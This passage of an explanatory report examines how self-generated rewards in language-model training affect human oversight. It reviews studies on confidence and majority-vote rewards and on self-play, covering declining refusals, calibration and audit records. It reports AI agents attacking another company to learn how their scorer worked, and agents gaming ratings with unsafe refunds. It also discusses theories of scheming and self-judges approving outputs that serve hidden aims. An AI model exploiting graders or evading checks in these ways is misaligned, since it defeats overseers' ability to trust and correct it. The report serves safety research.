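| Confidence formula | One line, but its value depends on the weights | Only by running the current model | Change the formula or prompts, or stop |
| Self-judging model | The criteria, but not how the weights apply them | By testing the judge on work that people have scored | Rewrite the criteria or retrain the judge |
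| Self-play loop | The rules, but not the tasks to come | Poorly, because tasks and solver change together | Change the rules or the data gate, or remove tasks |

A test for a sorting program might require the output 1, 2, 3 for the input 3, 1, 2. Anyone can read that requirement, and the test gives the same program the same result even after the model's weights change. People may still overlook a loophole, such as a program that stores the expected outputs instead of sorting. Once they find it, they can add a test that such a program fails.

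A person can learn very little about what a confidence formula will reward by reading it, because the rewards also depend on the model's probabilities, which change during training. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives its answer. If the model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.4, the rewards are −0.51 and −0.92. If training on other questions then changes these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, the rewards become −1.20 and −0.36. B now earns more than A, although the question, the answers and the formula are the same.

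Because these rewards mostly sharpen existing preferences, developers can sample the model before training to get a rough idea of which outputs will become more common. This forecast is least reliable for outputs that are rare at the start and take over later. Developers can also change the reward formula, but a formula based only on the model's probabilities can't detect that a particular confident answer is wrong, because that requires information from outside the model.

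A self-judging model's criteria are written in ordinary language, so they are easier to read than a formula, but reading them doesn't show how the model will apply them. In the Countdown experiment, one small model learned with one wording of the verification prompt but not with another. If the same weights write and judge the answers, each update can also change the judge, so the results of testing its verdicts before training may not hold later.

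People can read several parts of a self-play system, including the proposer's reward and the data gate. Zhao, Wu and colleagues also gave Absolute Zero's proposer the list of forbidden software packages, but reading that list doesn't show what a model learns from thousands of permitted programs. However, people can inspect the tasks as soon as the proposer writes them, which gives them something more concrete to examine than a confidence score.

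### The worry and its premises

Self-generated rewards could weaken human oversight because people correct a model's training partly through its reward. A self-generated reward adds no new human judgment, and it amplifies what the model already favours. Training may therefore, without anyone noticing, strengthen a tendency to behave in an unwanted way across many situations.

Changing the reward is one way to correct a model. If human raters find that a model flatters its users, they can rank flattering answers lower and train on the new rankings. People also choose the prompts, the filters and when training stops. Yang and colleagues also list tools, environments, safety constraints and independent audits as ways human intent still enters the process. Most of these controls are less specific than a reward. Removing a prompt prevents practice on it, whereas a lower reward for a flattering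 answer identifies which of several answers the training algorithm should make less likely.

Self-generated rewards add no fresh human judgment during training, but pretraining and later fine-tuning have already put a great deal of human judgment into the weights, and methods such as Internal Coherence Maximization try to draw it out. An answer key written years ago adds no fresh judgment during training either. Unlike self-generated rewards, though, it doesn't change as the model changes, so a person can still use it to detect drift.

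People can also evaluate the model from outside, whatever reward it trains on. Chen and colleagues distinguish loops where people review each change, loops where people audit the results of an automatic signal (most published work), and closed loops with no human review. They see the highest safety stakes in closed loops where the system also changes its own definition of "better", which are still rare in the literature. Outside evaluation weakens the worry considerably if it covers the right behaviour and someone acts on the results. But a model can pass a fixed test that may no longer measure what people want, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their classification takes the objective as given.

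The evidence for amplification is strongest for answers to training questions. It is less clear that making a model more certain of its maths answers would strengthen an unrelated disposition, such as a tendency to deceive. Amplification can also be beneficial, for example if it makes a model that usually refuses dangerous requests refuse them more consistently.

One objection to the last step, from amplification to harm that nobody notices, is that present methods collapse visibly. For example, a model may answer 0 to every maths problem. This protects against unnoticed harm in long runs with today's methods, but only if someone tests the model, because the reward can look excellent during a collapse. An unwanted change could also appear before the collapse, while benchmark scores are still rising. The objection will weaken as researchers get better at preventing collapse.

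The argument therefore explains how harm could occur but is not evidence that it has. The weight the argument deserves depends on whether training on self-generated rewards changes behaviour that those rewards don't directly target.

### Why an outside grader can be worse

Outside rewards carry their own risk, because a model rewarded for satisfying a grader can also do well by finding out how the grader works and exploiting its flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, judged in August 2026 that the agents did so mainly to learn how their scorer worked.

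This was an evaluation, not a training run, so it doesn't establish which kind of training produced the behaviour. It does show that agents may go far outside their task to learn about a grader.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version in simulations. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave seven leading models a record of earlier actions and the feedback on them. On average, the models chose an unsafe action in about 72% of cases, typically one that had earned good feedback but now harmed the user or the business. Without the record, no model chose an unsafe action. In a longer simulation of customer service, one agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. The models' weights stayed fixed, so these results concern feedback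 in the prompt, but the same incentive exists when ratings serve as a training reward.

A confidence reward removes this target because the score comes from the model's own token probabilities, so there is no separate grader to persuade. Breaking into another company's server wouldn't raise the score; only tampering with the training system itself would. The reward is also fixed once the text ends, so later events can't affect it and it need not favour plans with distant results. It may still favour some planning within a solution, because an early choice can make later tokens easier to predict.

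The choice of reward could affect whether a model schemes, meaning that it behaves well during training or testing so that it can pursue a hidden aim later. In theory, scheming is more likely when rewards depend on long-run outcomes, because these favour models that form and protect long-term plans, and when there is an outside grader to deceive. On this view, rewarding a model's confidence in short maths solutions is comparatively unlikely to produce scheming.

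The same theory is less comforting about a model that already has a hidden aim, because a confidence reward would strengthen a response that served that aim if it was also the more confident one. An outside check marks a wrong answer as wrong however confident the model is. The experiments on confidence and agreement rewards have measured accuracy, refusals and calibration, but not hidden aims, so both sides of this argument remain theoretical.

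When a model judges its own outputs, part of the grader problem returns. The model has no outside grader to exploit, but its outputs can still receive favorable verdicts because of the judge's weaknesses, such as the biases about length, formatting and tone that Yu and colleagues measured.

More worryingly, a model with a hidden aim might approve its own outputs because they serve that aim. The writer and judge would have the same weights, so they could favour the same things without communicating. This too is theory. Researchers have observed ordinary bias and error, which are enough to corrupt a reward. The time horizon of a self-judged reward depends on the judge's instructions. If the judge assesses a finished paragraph, the horizon is as short as with a confidence reward, but if it assesses whether a month-long plan succeeded, the reward depends on long-run outcomes.

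### Refusals after majority-vote training

The most direct evidence on behaviour amplification comes from *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026). The researchers applied TTRL to five instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Before and after training, they gave the models jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. A separate safety model judged whether each response was harmful, and the attack success rate is the share of prompts that produced a harmful response.

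Each model was trained in three separate runs, on AMC maths problems alone, on those problems mixed with jailbreak prompts, and on those problems mixed with 50 ordinary instructions. The table gives the attack success rate on JailbreakV-28k, a set of jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Before | Maths only | With jailbreak prompts | With ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27% | 24% | 5% | 38% |
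| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22% | 21% | 10% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9% | 7% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–5% | 4% | 1% | 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Training on maths alone barely changed the rates. Results were similar on two other sets of jailbreak prompts, except that Llama-3.2-3B's rate on one of them fell from 35% to 5%. This is some reassurance that sharpening answers in one subject doesn't automatically weaken refusals elsewhere.

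Adding jailbreak prompts to the training data mostly made the models refuse more. Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL reinforces whichever behaviour is already dominant, refusal or compliance, but their results only partly support this. Before training, three models gave harmful responses to most prompts designed to jailbreak Llama-3-8B, so training on such prompts should have raised the rate in all three. It rose from 82% to 94% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but barely changed in Llama-3-8B (90% to 88%) and fell from 74% to zero in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

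Khattar and colleagues attribute the stronger effect on refusals to the way their program extracted answers, which was to count the last token of each response as its answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few phrases, while harmful responses have more varied endings. If six of ten responses comply and each ends differently, while the other four refuse and end with "sorry", the majority vote picks "sorry" and rewards the refusals. A detail of the parser, which few people would consider part of a model's values, thus helped determine which behaviour training strengthened.

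More refusals aren't necessarily a sign of better judgment, because a model that falls back on stock phrases will produce fewer useful responses as well as fewer harmful ones. After training with one set of jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-1B often said a maths question was a classic problem whose answer was 0. Its AMC accuracy fell from 6.2% to 1.2%, whereas training on maths alone raised it to 10.8%.

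The results with ordinary instructions are more troubling, because a deployed model receives mostly harmless requests. Attack success rose in all five models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it rose by 11 points while AMC accuracy improved from 8.0% to 14.4%, almost as much as without the added instructions. Someone who followed only the maths score would have called this run a success without noticing that the model had become easier to attack.

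The cause is uncertain. Khattar and colleagues suggest that training rewarded the models for following instructions and so made them more compliant in general. But for open-ended instructions, the vote compared only the last tokens of the responses, which is a very poor measure of whether a response followed the instruction. The models also trained without a drift penalty, and no comparison run used an outside reward to score responses to the same prompts. Earlier research found that ordinary instruction tuning can also weaken refusals, so the effect may not be specific to majority voting.

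Giving no reward unless the majority answer was a number partly solved the problem. Under this rule, the jailbreak prompts no longer changed Qwen2.5-0.5B's refusals or reduced its gain in maths. The rule failed against prompts designed to get round it, but it shows that, for ordinary mixtures, people can correct a self-generated reward by limiting where it applies.

### Safety after self-play

One of the first public warning signs came from Absolute Zero, in which a Llama-3.1-8B model trained by Zhao, Wu and colleagues wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and reported several instances of concerning text from the same model. They concluded that self-play still needs human oversight and said their work had not addressed how to manage such systems safely.

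The sentence about outsmarting machines may only describe the proposer's job of setting hard puzzles, although it sounds like a declaration of intent. The proposer earns the most reward for tasks that the solver usually fails but occasionally solves. Zhao, Wu and colleagues don't report how often such text appeared, or whether the same model produced it before training or after training on human-written tasks. The sentence is a reason to read what a model writes during self-play, but it is very weak evidence that self-play gave the model a hostile aim.

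Shao, Ren and colleagues later tested Absolute Zero models more systematically. They use the word "misevolution" for cases where a system that improves itself changes in unintended and harmful ways. They gave harmful requests from established safety tests to four Qwen2.5 models, before and after Absolute Zero training. For the first three tests in the table, the score is the share of responses that an automatic judge classed as safe. For RedCode-Gen, which asks for malicious programs and which they ran only on the Coder models, the score is the share of requests the model refused.

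| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64.0 → 59.5% | 59.0 → 56.3% | 75.4 → 69.2% | |
| 14B | 64.8 → 57.0% | 70.3 → 58.7% | 78.2 → 70.8% | |
| Coder 7B | 70.5 → 63.5% | 70.0 → 59.3% | 82.1 → 72.7% | 31.3 → 0.6% |
| Coder 14B | 66.5 → 60.8% | 55.3 → 45.0% | 73.4 → 67.7% | 32.5 → 5.0% |

All 14 scores fell. HarmBench has 400 requests, so each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and the smaller drops could each be due to chance. SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 requests, so its drops of six to nine points are hard to dismiss as chance. The most striking change was on RedCode-Gen, where the 7B Coder model refused 50 of 160 requests for malicious code before training and one afterwards.

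The team also repeated the training of two 7B models for 200 steps, testing them every ten. Safety declined gradually, so regular testing could have caught the change early. Extra safety training after self-play raised the plain 7B model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still a little below its original 64%.

SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer from increasingly difficult tasks that it generates, changed in a similar way. Before training, it avoided phishing websites and refused some harmful instructions. Afterwards, its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% overall, and from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites. The rate fell in one category, tasks involving CAPTCHAs, from 44.4% to 12.5%.

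These studies show that safety can decline during self-play even when none of the tasks is openly harmful, but they don't show that the self-generated part of training causes the decline. In Absolute Zero, an interpreter checks the answers, so the reward doesn't reflect the model's confidence. To isolate the effect of self-written tasks, researchers would need to train the same models with the same algorithm on human-written programming tasks, which the study didn't do.

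There are two further reasons to suspect a broader cause. The four Qwen models had not been instruction-tuned, so their initial refusals probably did not come from thorough safety training and may have been easy to lose. In another experiment by Shao, Ren and colleagues, a coding agent's refusals of malicious requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it received notes on strategies from its own earlier work, even though its weights did not change. A strong focus on completing tasks may weaken refusals, whatever causes that focus.

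### When confidence stops being a warning

When a model is well calibrated, people can check its low-confidence answers first. Rewarding confidence can make it a less reliable guide to which answers need checking.

Some methods train calibration directly. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a stated confidence as a bet. A confident answer earns a large reward if it is right and a large penalty if it is wrong. The logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way to set such bets, gives log c for a right answer with confidence c and log(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

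p · log c + (1 − p) · log(1 − c)

which is highest when c = p. With p = 0.6, stating 60% earns −0.67 on average and stating 95% earns −1.23, so exaggeration costs reward. A reward for confidence alone keeps only the term log c. It gives −0.51 for 60% and −0.05 for 95%, whether or not the answer is right. The betting reward needs to know whether each answer was correct, which is the information that an intrinsic reward lacks.

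Outside rewards don't guarantee calibration either. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback tended to score responses higher when they expressed high confidence, regardless of their quality. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the way RLVR is structured also causes overconfidence. A reward that depends only on whether the complete response is right doesn't reward a model for expressing doubt, so training can concentrate probability on a few responses. Even so, RLVR gives a confident wrong answer no reward, while a confidence reward may give it the highest reward in the group.

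Agreement among samples can lose its value as a warning in the same way. For example, a model's most common answer might take 70% of its samples on questions it gets right and 45% on questions it gets wrong. A person could then review every question with less than 55% agreement. Each full step of majority-vote training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e. After three steps, agreement rises to about 98% on the first group and 94% on the second, so all the errors pass the 55% threshold.

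In this example, the model is still more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones, so a person with enough known answers could set a new threshold of about 96%. But telling 98% from 94% takes many more samples than telling 70% from 45%. With eight samples per question, all eight agree for 84% of correct answers and 62% of wrong ones, so most errors look certain. If training raises confidence in wrong answers above confidence in correct ones, no new threshold can restore the original order.

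After maths training with Intuitor, a model's confidence remained a good guide to whether its answers were correct, but it became a weaker guide in Jin and colleagues' programming experiments. Overseers therefore have to use questions with known answers to check, for each model and subject, whether low confidence still signals a likely error.

Yu and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a calibration probe that would track the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy throughout training and flag answers that change with slight rewording of the question. A simpler precaution is to monitor with a signal that isn't part of the reward, such as the confidence that a frozen earlier version assigns to the new model's answers. Training then doesn't directly optimize that signal, although the frozen model may share many of the new model's mistakes.

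### What rules and developers require

Annex XI of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document "what the model is designed to optimise for", along with their training methods, their main design choices and the reasons for them, and the origin of their training data. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk must also document evaluation results and, where applicable, describe adversarial testing. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, can request the documentation, but the Act doesn't require providers to publish all of it.

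Stating what a model is designed to optimise for is informative when the reward comes from a test suite, but much less so when it comes from the model's own confidence. A provider could accurately write "average self-certainty of the output" and tell a regulator almost nothing about the behaviour that training strengthened. The requirement to explain design choices and their assumptions is potentially more useful, because the provider would have to explain why it expected confidence to go with correctness in this model, and a regulator could ask for the evidence. Self-written tasks raise a similar difficulty for the rule on data origins, since a provider could truthfully answer "the model wrote them" without disclosing the seed examples, the proposer's instructions or the gate that tasks had to pass.

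In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe under stated conditions. Engineers use them for nuclear plants and railways. A safety case for a training run covers what could go wrong while the model is still learning, whereas documentation under Annex XI describes a model that a provider puts on the market. OpenAI's proposal does not create a legal duty.

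Such a case could naturally cover self-generated rewards. The developer would have to argue that the reward is correlated with the intended behaviour at the start, that regular tests would reveal if this stopped being true, and that someone would then halt the run in time. The second claim is the hardest to support, because evidence from before training may no longer hold as the weights change. A convincing case would therefore need stopping conditions set before the run begins, such as a maximum fall in refusals or a maximum gap between agreement and accuracy.

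### Records that would allow an audit

An auditor who arrives after training can't reconstruct a self-generated reward from its formula alone. The auditor also needs the weights that produced the scores. The necessary records depend on the kind of reward:

| Kind of reward | Records |
|---|---|
| Any self-generated reward | Exact reward code, including answer extraction; saved versions of the model; sampled outputs with their scores |
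| Confidence | Token probabilities behind the sampled scores |
| Majority vote | Each answer's share of the vote and the resulting pseudo-label |
| Self-judging | The judge's instructions and version, its verdicts, and its results on a fixed set of human-scored work |
| Self-play | Accepted and rejected tasks, the gate's reasons, and the solver's success rates |

Storage isn't a serious obstacle for models of the size used in most of this research. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Saving them every 50 steps of a 1,000-step run would take about 280 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

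The longest majority-vote run by Shafayat and colleagues produced about 768,000 solutions, more than people could realistically read. If one in 1,000 showed some unwanted behaviour, the logs would contain about 768 examples. A random sample of 1,000 solutions would have a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance, though the reader would still have to recognise the behaviour. Reading the outputs with the highest rewards as well would help, because training strengthens those most.

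The records should also include what people decided and why. If a team stops a run when a labelled validation score peaks, or picks the best of 16 runs, human judgment has helped shape the model. If that choice isn't recorded, the training looks more autonomous than it was, and nobody can repeat the procedure on a task that has no known answers.

The record should also include independent tests, run at fixed intervals, whose results never enter the reward. Yang and colleagues recommend separately evaluating the model's abilities, the accuracy of its feedback, and the quality of the tasks it practises on. The experiments on refusals suggest also testing behaviour that training isn't meant to change. Khattar and colleagues would not have detected the rise in harmful responses from their maths scores, and Absolute Zero was not intended to make models more willing to write malicious code.

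Records make correction possible only if someone can act on them. Shao, Ren and colleagues recommend a log that nobody can alter, safety tests before each update takes effect, human review of any change to a system's basic goals, and a tested way to return to an earlier version. Yu and colleagues suggest tracing the origin of all training data and periodically rescoring random samples. If the new scores differ too much from the old, the system would withhold that batch from training.

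When a reward is self-generated, something other than the current model has to do the second scoring, because a model that has drifted may agree perfectly with its own scores. Neither group has tested its full set of safeguards on a training run, so it is unknown how much drift they would catch or how often they would stop a healthy run by mistake. Keeping code, models and logs is still useful. After Zhao, Wu and colleagues released theirs, another team used the public models to find a decline in safety that the original benchmarks had not measured.
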